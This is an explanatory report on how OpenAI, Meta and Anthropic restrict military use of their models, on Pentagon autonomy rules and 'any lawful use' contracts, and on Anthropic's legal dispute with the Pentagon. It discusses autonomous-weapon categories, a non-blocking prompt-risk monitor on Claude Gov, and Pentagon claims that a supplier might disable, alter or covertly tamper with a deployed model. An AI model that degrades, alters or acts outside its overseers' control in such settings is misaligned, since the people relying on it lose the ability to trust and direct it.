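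The version in force since 20 November 2026 keeps the weapons item word for word but adds a paragraph headed "OpenAI-approved use". This paragraph lets OpenAI grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", which it does not list, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. Even approved customers must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must not use the tools for mass domestic surveillance or to escape legal oversight.

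These limits come from a separate set of principles, which OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced that July, some months after the company agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. In them OpenAI declines to distinguish offence from defence, arguing that the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose and context. Work on targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it require "heightened scrutiny". In December 2024 OpenAI had assured the public that its technology would not go into systems designed to harm people. By July 2026 it was instead considering how much human judgment such systems preserved. OpenAI acknowledged "an evolution in our approach", while Google's leaders conceded less about changes in their own.

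The usage policy now refers customers to these principles, which OpenAI can change. The company expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into "case law". Unlike courts, which normally publish their cases, OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, so far as law and security allow, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders can therefore read the weapons ban and the rules for exceptions without learning what OpenAI has approved.

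### Llama: one ban, different users

Meta kept its ban but exempted selected users. Its Llama models are open-weight, meaning that anyone who accepts the licence can download them and run them on their own computers. An appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces the rules for Llama 2, which include a clause structured much like OpenAI's. The clause prohibited "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", including any use "related to" items on a list that starts with "military, warfare" and also covers espionage and anything subject to US arms export rules. The phrase "related to" is broad enough to cover administrative uses, such as an army's filing system.

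*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report of 1 November 2024, describes a military tool called ChatBIT that six Chinese researchers built on Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research academy. The researchers meant ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and inform operational decisions, and hoped to apply it later to strategic planning and command. They trained it further on only 100,000 records of military dialogue, and a Meta vice-president doubted that so little data could achieve much. Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

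The following Monday Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced that Llama was available to US agencies working on defence and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the partners. It also describes Oracle building a tool to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI, a data company, adapting Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Those missions are close to what the Chinese researchers hoped ChatBIT would do. A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that the company had also extended access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

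Clegg's post did not mention the ban. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* called the move an exception to Meta's policy, while Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, thought it appeared to contravene the policy. "Exception" is more accurate, since a company can waive its own usage policy for customers it chooses. But a reader of the public terms would not learn that Meta had waived it.

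Meta's only later changes to its acceptable use policies made them stricter. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for the models it released in 2025, keeps the military ban, adds references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons, and contains no exception for governments. The older ban also remains on Meta's website in the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies and their partners can seek exceptions to both policies by emailing a detailed request. Meta decides "on a case-by-case basis" and gives no criteria.

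Clegg argued that American open models should become the world's standard because rivals such as China were racing to build their own, and that governments are responsible for using AI in line with international law. This is mostly an argument about which country's military to help. If the original concern was bodily harm, Clegg would have needed to argue that American forces cause less of it, or cause it under better rules. That is a respectable position, but Meta's terms don't distinguish between militaries in this way.

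This matters less than it might because Meta has little means of enforcing its terms against either army. The company says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces. Meta could object to ChatBIT but had no way to shut it down.

### Three uses under the two methods

Three sample uses show most of the difference between replacing a category and granting exceptions. The Llama column gives the answers for an American defence contractor. For the Chinese army, every answer in that column would be no.

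| Use | OpenAI before January 2024 | OpenAI from January 2024 to October 2025 | OpenAI since November 2026 | Llama since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising repair manuals for military aircraft | No | Yes | With approval | Yes |
| Spotting a drone so that an interceptor can hit it | No | Yes, on OpenAI's reading | With an exception | Probably |
| Ranking enemy positions for an air strike | No | Probably not | With an exception and human judgment | Unclear |

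The best argument for OpenAI's 2024 change is that it allowed work few people would object to, such as summarising repair manuals. A ban on "military" use rules out that work, though it is easy to apply because the company mostly needs to know who the customer is. A ban based on harm treats every army alike, so the January 2024 clause alone would also have let the Chinese air force summarise its manuals. It also requires someone to find out what the customer is doing and be willing to call it harmful. In the Anduril case, that judgement fell to OpenAI, which had a partnership to defend.

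The January 2024 rule should have covered the air strike. Even if ranking software is not itself a weapon, an officer who uses it to choose what to bomb is using the service to harm others. Suchman's worry applies more to earlier steps, such as sorting intelligence or planning fuel, where a supplier can say that the harm comes later and from somebody else.

It is unclear whether Meta's exception covers the same strike, because Clegg gave examples but no limits. "Identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities" could mean finding weak passwords or finding a gap in an air defence. An exception can be narrower than a rewritten policy and easier to withdraw, but only if the company states what it covers. Anthropic has also made exceptions for government customers. OpenAI now combines both methods, with a broad ban on weapons for the general public and separate terms for partners it approves.

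## Two phrases in Pentagon policy: "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "any lawful use"

OpenAI requires its approved government partners to preserve human judgment over the use of force, and Google's classified agreement excludes autonomous weapons only if they lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The Pentagon has used similar wording since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In January 2026 the Pentagon also ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use" of the models it buys. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the January order does not define "any lawful use".

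### What the directive covers

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the original directive in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It sets requirements but does not ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does:

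- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering the munition.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
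- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon can also do this, but its operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

People often describe weapons as having a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Under the directive, a supervised ("on the loop") weapon is a type of autonomous weapon, not a separate category as the labels suggest, so supervision alone does not exempt it from the rules for autonomous weapons.

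The main rule for autonomous weapons is *senior review*. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into operational use. Before development, they verify seven things, including a design that allows appropriate human judgment, limits on the time and area of an attack, the risk to people and things that are not targets, plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.

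Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by engaging objects such as incoming missiles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the general requirement for human judgment, which is in a different paragraph.

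The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Code that chose a power station and shut it down on its own would therefore fall outside the policy.

The last exclusion probably matters most to AI companies. A language model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to an officer is arguably staff software, not a weapon system. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. Yet *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an April 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, stated that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model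 inside an autonomous weapon. If both accounts are right, the military was relying heavily on such models in combat, in a role that the directive may not cover.

### One drone, five versions

A *loitering munition* is a small drone with a warhead. It circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. Small differences in how it works change its category.

| How the munition works | Category | Senior review |
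|---|---|---|
| The operator watches its video and picks one tank | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator picks a particular column of tanks, and the munition hits one of them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model within a set area | Autonomous | Twice |
| The same, but the operator can call off the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Twice |
| It carries a camera instead of a warhead and sends coordinates to artillery | Outside the directive | No |

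The line between the second version and the third comes from the glossary, where a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group" but a particular model of tank is not. In both versions the machine decides which tank to destroy, but in the second a person has seen the formation and chosen it, while in the third nobody has seen the target.

The fourth version needs review even though it has a cancel button, because it hunts tanks and the exemption for supervised weapons covers only defence. The fifth version doesn't need review, even though strikes on its coordinates may kill just as many people, because the drone itself is unarmed.

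Many real munitions can work in more than one of these ways. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous for the exemption only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous, based only on doctrine and policy, even though they could act autonomously. Like "principal purpose" in Google's pledge, "intended" doesn't limit what a weapon is able to do. In wartime, an order or a software setting could turn the first version of the drone into the third. The directive forbids commanders to do this without specific approval, so the safeguard depends on a commander asking for it under pressure.

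### Judgment without control

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be *designed to allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. "Allow" is weaker than "require", although other provisions oblige the people who use these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. "Levels" implies that the amount of judgment varies from weapon to weapon. Because the policy includes commanders, the judgment may come from someone far away who gave an order hours earlier.

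The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The phrase does not require manual control of the weapon or a human in the loop.

With the third loitering munition, the commander chooses the tank model, the area and the hours, and is supposed to know whether only the enemy is driving vehicles there that look like that tank. Nobody approves the strike after launch. The munition must be designed to break off, or request further input, if it cannot finish within the time and area the commander intended. Under those conditions, it could satisfy the directive.

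There is a decent case for leaving the amount of judgment open. A gun that defends a ship has seconds to hit an incoming missile, so requiring a person to approve every shot would make it useless. But if every weapon followed a rule loose enough for that gun, a drone could hunt people in a town with equally little human judgment. The word "appropriate" lets reviewers ask for more judgment with the drone than with the gun. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the policy as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies.

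The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" rules out little until somebody applies it, and the people who apply it work for the department that wrote it. Google's reviewers were in a similar position with the company's 2018 pledge. But most of what the Pentagon's reviewers verify is more concrete than "appropriate". For example, they could refuse to approve a drone that had failed its tests without having to decide what level of human judgment is appropriate.

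Pentagon officials do not always describe the policy accurately. In June 2026 one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong by the directive's own definitions, because an autonomous weapon is one that can proceed without its operator. The statement is true only if "in the loop" means that a person decided to launch. An AI company that relied on the official's phrase might find that it had agreed to weapons that can proceed without their operator after launch.

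### The order for "any lawful use"

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race in which speed wins. The memo launched seven projects, including one on swarms of AI-enabled systems and one on AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). It required officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

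Two sentences near the end concern the limits companies set on the use of their models. In the first, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the second, he directed the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 8 July 2026.

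Under such a clause, the law would replace the limits in a company's usage policy, so a company that had banned weapons development there could no longer hold the Pentagon to the ban. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and the Pentagon broke with the company in February. OpenAI quickly signed a deal that accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Google followed in April. By May eight suppliers had agreed to some version of the standard.

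The wording varies, but Google's "any lawful government purpose" is no narrower than Hegseth's "any lawful use." Having eight suppliers affects every later negotiation, because if one refused a particular use, an officer could switch to another company's model.

### Which rules count as law, and who decides

"Lawful" plainly requires compliance with the Constitution and acts of Congress, but this is a weaker limit than it sounds because Congress has passed little legislation on the subject. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. On autonomous weapons, Congress had mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it, and must report each year until 2029 on the lethal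 autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys.

A lawful use must also comply with the law of war, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The law of war has no specific rule on how much a human must decide, which is why Human Rights Watch wants governments to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" also accepts the American reading of existing treaties. The United States would therefore accept software that planned the use of tear gas to rescue downed aircrew as lawful, even if other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagreed.

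It is harder to say whether a use is "lawful" if it breaks internal policy, such as Directive 3000.09. The directive binds the department's staff, so a company might argue that it is not. The company could add that the Pentagon drafted the standard clause, so any ambiguity should count against the Pentagon. But official texts distinguish law from policy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires military AI to comply with "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance", which would be redundant if "laws" included policies and guidance. Hegseth's memo sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". If breaking those requirements made a use unlawful, the board could change what was lawful by granting a waiver, which would be odd.

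The better reading, then, is that "any lawful use" does not incorporate the directive unless the contract does so, as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon does by citing it. Either way, what the phrase permits can change over time. Without the directive, it changes with acts of Congress, treaties and the government's interpretation of both. If the contract incorporates the directive without fixing the version, it can also change when the Pentagon rewrites the directive, which the Pentagon can do by itself.

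Hegseth's memo names no one to settle disagreements about what is lawful. In practice, commanders and military lawyers decide first. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a sensible rule about blame, but it also means that the Pentagon judges its own compliance. A supplier that disagreed could go to court over its contract, but only if it learned about the use.

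Congress could block the Reagan administration's new reading of the ABM Treaty because officials had announced it, but a legal opinion about a classified AI system might never become public.

### Did the memo drop the human judgment rule?

The public text of Hegseth's January memo does not support Human Rights Watch's claim that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The memo never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and the Pentagon does not normally cancel a directive without mentioning it. The document that replaced the 2012 version of the directive cancelled it by name.

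Officials' later actions also suggest that the directive remained in force after January. In April the Congressional Research Service described its requirements as current. In June a Pentagon official cited it as current policy, and President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, which would make little sense if it had lapsed.

Human Rights Watch was nevertheless right to worry about the memo. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements such as the directive. The directive has its own, narrower waiver, which only the deputy secretary can grant, and it is unclear whether the board can bypass it. Hegseth also wrote in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,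 Autonomous Weapons Rules*, read the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. There is also a classified annex.

A waiver for one drone programme might not count as a change to the directive, in which case the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress within 30 days. Congress might learn of the waiver later from the annual report on approvals and deployments. The requirement remained, but the Pentagon gained a way to depart from it in particular cases without changing the wording.

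### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. The update was to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

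That policy includes reliable and controllable AI and accountability for commanders, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander who learned the next morning that a drone had hit the wrong vehicle, and then grounded the rest, would have taken corrective action. If the revised directive replaced human judgment with controllability, it would shift attention from the decision to use force to what happens afterwards. There is no evidence that the drafters plan this.

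Opinions differed on how worrying the order was. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would protect troops and allies if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) guessed that the revision might relax the threshold for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep it for lethal ones. Horowitz was less concerned because he trusted the armed forces to insist on weapons that work reliably. Reliability is a safeguard, since no commander wants a drone that attacks at random, but a reliable drone can still hit a target it should not have been ordered to attack.

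The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December. It had moved quickly on the weapons themselves. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal schedule, dated 30 November, under which the command should begin operating by October 2027. Its milestones include guidance to the forces, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but no new rules on autonomy. The 2023 text therefore still appears to be in force, although the Pentagon could have changed it without publishing the result, because the law requires notice to the committees and not to the public.

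NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers the ability to interfere, whether or not a company ever uses it. Since a company should have no means of cutting off the service, even a limit that survived in the contract would be hard to enforce. The rule also favours running models inside government facilities, because a company that serves a model from its own data centres can always turn it off.

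Agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), read this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since it refers to repeated conduct and the policy section does not contain the words "any lawful use". A company that negotiated one limit openly and kept no means of switching off the model could argue that it had done nothing inconsistent with the policy, but few companies would want to risk their government business on that argument.

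### Congress tries to say what judgment means

The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, offered a way to write the phrase into law. On 10 June 2026, five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang recounts that the text came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

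Under the draft, systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, have fail-safes that return control to a person, give operators enough data to monitor them, and record how they selected targets. They would also have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures and near misses. It would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting.

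Liang describes these provisions as elaborating the principle of human judgment, while NOTUS reports that the text does not detail what that judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, since the draft lists features that the machine must have, but a drone could have all of them while its operator was not paying attention. Even so, the list is stricter than the directive. The third loitering munition, which nobody can call back, might fail it, while the fourth, which has a cancel button, would probably pass. The Senate draft would thus push autonomous weapons towards human supervision, without requiring anyone to approve each strike.

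The House version tells the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, taking into account many of the same issues, but leaves more of the decisions to the Pentagon. The House passed that bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate's remained stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released a final version on 8 December. The Senate committee's wording had no legal force at that point, and a draft provision can change or disappear when the two chambers settle on one text.

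For the companies, the most important part of the Senate draft may be the requirement to comply with Pentagon policy. A use that breaks Directive 3000.09 is probably still "lawful" now under the contracts that eight suppliers have accepted. If an act of Congress required weapons to follow Pentagon policy, breaking the directive would also break the law, and every "any lawful use" clause would become stricter without renegotiation. The Pentagon could still loosen the clauses by revising the directive, except for any requirements that Congress had written into the act.

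## Anthropic's two exceptions and the dispute with the Pentagon

By early 2026 Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for almost anything the law allows. It excluded two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", and refused to drop these exceptions when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Two federal courts have ruled on that decision, with opposite results.

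### From a general ban to two limits

Anthropic's general usage policy bans weapons work by ordinary customers, but government customers got looser terms. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. That policy had always prohibited the two uses that Anthropic later refused to allow.

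Meta kept its ban on military use and exempted customers it chose. Anthropic's government terms came to allow military use with specific exceptions, because the company offered in negotiations to drop nearly all its restrictions except two. With only those limits left, an officer could ask Claude to rank enemy positions for an air strike, as long as a person decided what to hit. The terms would probably also have allowed code that shut down a power station, because Anthropic already permitted offensive cyber operations. Critics had stronger grounds to object to target ranking under Google's 2018 pledge, since it might "directly facilitate" injury.

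### Where the limits were written

Accounts differ on whether the two limits were in the contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Lin instead placed them in a usage policy accepted by the Pentagon's "platform partners", the companies through which it reached Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also pointed to the terms of service in Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor, a company that deals with the Pentagon directly and brings in others. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) refers to "contractual prohibitions", which fits either account, because a usage policy becomes part of a contract once a customer accepts it.

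The limits were therefore binding terms in at least one of the agreements through which Claude was supplied to the Pentagon, but the rulings do not establish that the July 2025 contract repeated them. If only the partner had accepted the policy, a forbidden use might have given Anthropic a claim against the partner but not the armed forces.

Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the limits technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

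For most of this time, the Pentagon did not object to the limits. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Under the American rule on repeated performance, that record would make it hard for either side to claim that the terms had never meant anything. The Pentagon did not claim this, and wanted to change the wording rather than reinterpret it.

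### What the two phrases cover

Anthropic's limit covers "lethal autonomous warfare", a term that does not appear in Directive 3000.09, which regulates autonomous weapon systems. The D.C. Circuit's opinion quotes a description from the case record of what the phrase might mean in practice, in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the conditions for attack are met, and launches the strike. This is close to the directive's idea of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. Anthropic's limit would probably cover a loitering munition that used Claude to hunt for any tank of a certain model. It is less clear whether the limit applies if an officer can call off the attack. The directive still classes that weapon as autonomous, but someone who took "autonomous" to mean that nobody was watching would not.

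The Pentagon's own promise was narrower than Anthropic's limit. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hardly any weapon fits that description, because a person decides to launch even a munition that finds its own target. The Pentagon could therefore have kept Parnell's promise while doing what Anthropic's limit forbade.

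Parnell also said that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, and that such surveillance was illegal. If it was illegal, "all lawful uses" already excluded it, and a separate clause would have added nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about the law, writing to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

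If an agency bought location records from data brokers and had Claude reconstruct the movements of everyone in a city, each purchase might be lawful, but most people would call the result mass surveillance. An official who used the phrase only for illegal surveillance would not call it that. Amodei and Parnell could therefore both oppose "mass surveillance of Americans" but disagree about this case.

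Judges have paraphrased Anthropic's surveillance limit in ways that change its scope. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit called it a refusal to authorise "mass domestic surveillance". The same court's September opinion begins by describing a prohibition on "domestic surveillance", without the word "mass". A wiretap on one suspected spy in Virginia is domestic surveillance, but Anthropic's limit would not have prohibited it.

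### A question about one operation

American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Lin recounts an episode that appears to involve this raid, but does not name the operation. According to a declaration by Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation in a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software.

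The record does not show what the executive wanted to know. Lin noted that the question could have been about whether Claude was able to do the work, whether the work was legal or moral, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the work. Before Hegseth acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

Michael took the question as a sign of hostility. He wrote in a 2 March memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use "clearly permitted" by the existing terms during active military operations. In his view, a supplier was second-guessing the armed forces and might do more than ask next time. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

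Both statements can be true, because a company can ask how its product is used without objecting to that use. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product has few ways to find out except by asking. But a commander who learned during a campaign that the supplier was asking could reasonably wonder what would happen if the company disliked the answer.

The two sides agreed on what the limits meant. Michael thought the terms permitted the operation, and Amodei did not object to it. The D.C. Circuit's majority nevertheless described a dispute over whether the prohibitions "barred the use of Claude" in an ongoing operation. That description is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, unless the judges meant the Pentagon's uncertainty before Amodei replied.

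### The Pentagon's case

The negotiations over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools, began in autumn 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March.

Hegseth's main argument was that a supplier must not hold "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He took this to mean that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin treated it as an offer to be flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

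Michael's worry had some basis, because an exception that depends on a phone call is little use to an officer with minutes to act. OpenAI and Meta also reserve the right to approve exceptions, but an office can settle those by email before work starts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

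Another argument concerns accountability. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army, and Congress can change the law, but Anthropic is unelected and can normally rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. This is a good reason for a government to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. It is a weaker reason to punish the company for offering them, especially since Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

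### Anthropic's case

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

If a later Claude made fewer mistakes than a trained soldier, the reliability argument would no longer apply, and Anthropic would need another reason to keep the limit. Most of the surveillance argument would still apply, since a more capable model would make it easier to watch everyone. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", a reason that depends on neither argument.

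Amodei presented the limits as technical advice to the Pentagon. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that they came from knowing how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude to another supplier if it wanted to.

Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon's compromise wording would let the department set the safeguards aside at will. Google's later agreement shows how a clause can allow this, since the Pentagon can satisfy the agreement's limit on autonomous weapons by deciding that its own oversight is "appropriate". Anthropic had good reason to care about such qualifiers because it would seldom learn how the Pentagon had applied them.

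### The refusal and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

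On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

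Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in effect, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Hegseth had used two statutes. Both let an agency exclude a supplier that creates a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently. The Congressional Research Service's April report does not distinguish between them, but Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that they are separate authorities.

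| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology used by agencies |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
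| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because Congress sends challenges under § 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit.

### The California ruling

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Michael had written in his memo that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic "an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed because she read § 3252 as a law about covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking questions or insisting on a clause.

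The Pentagon's technical case also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could do neither, because a deployed model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and any replacement has to pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before delivery. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

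Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth was required to determine that less drastic measures would not work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

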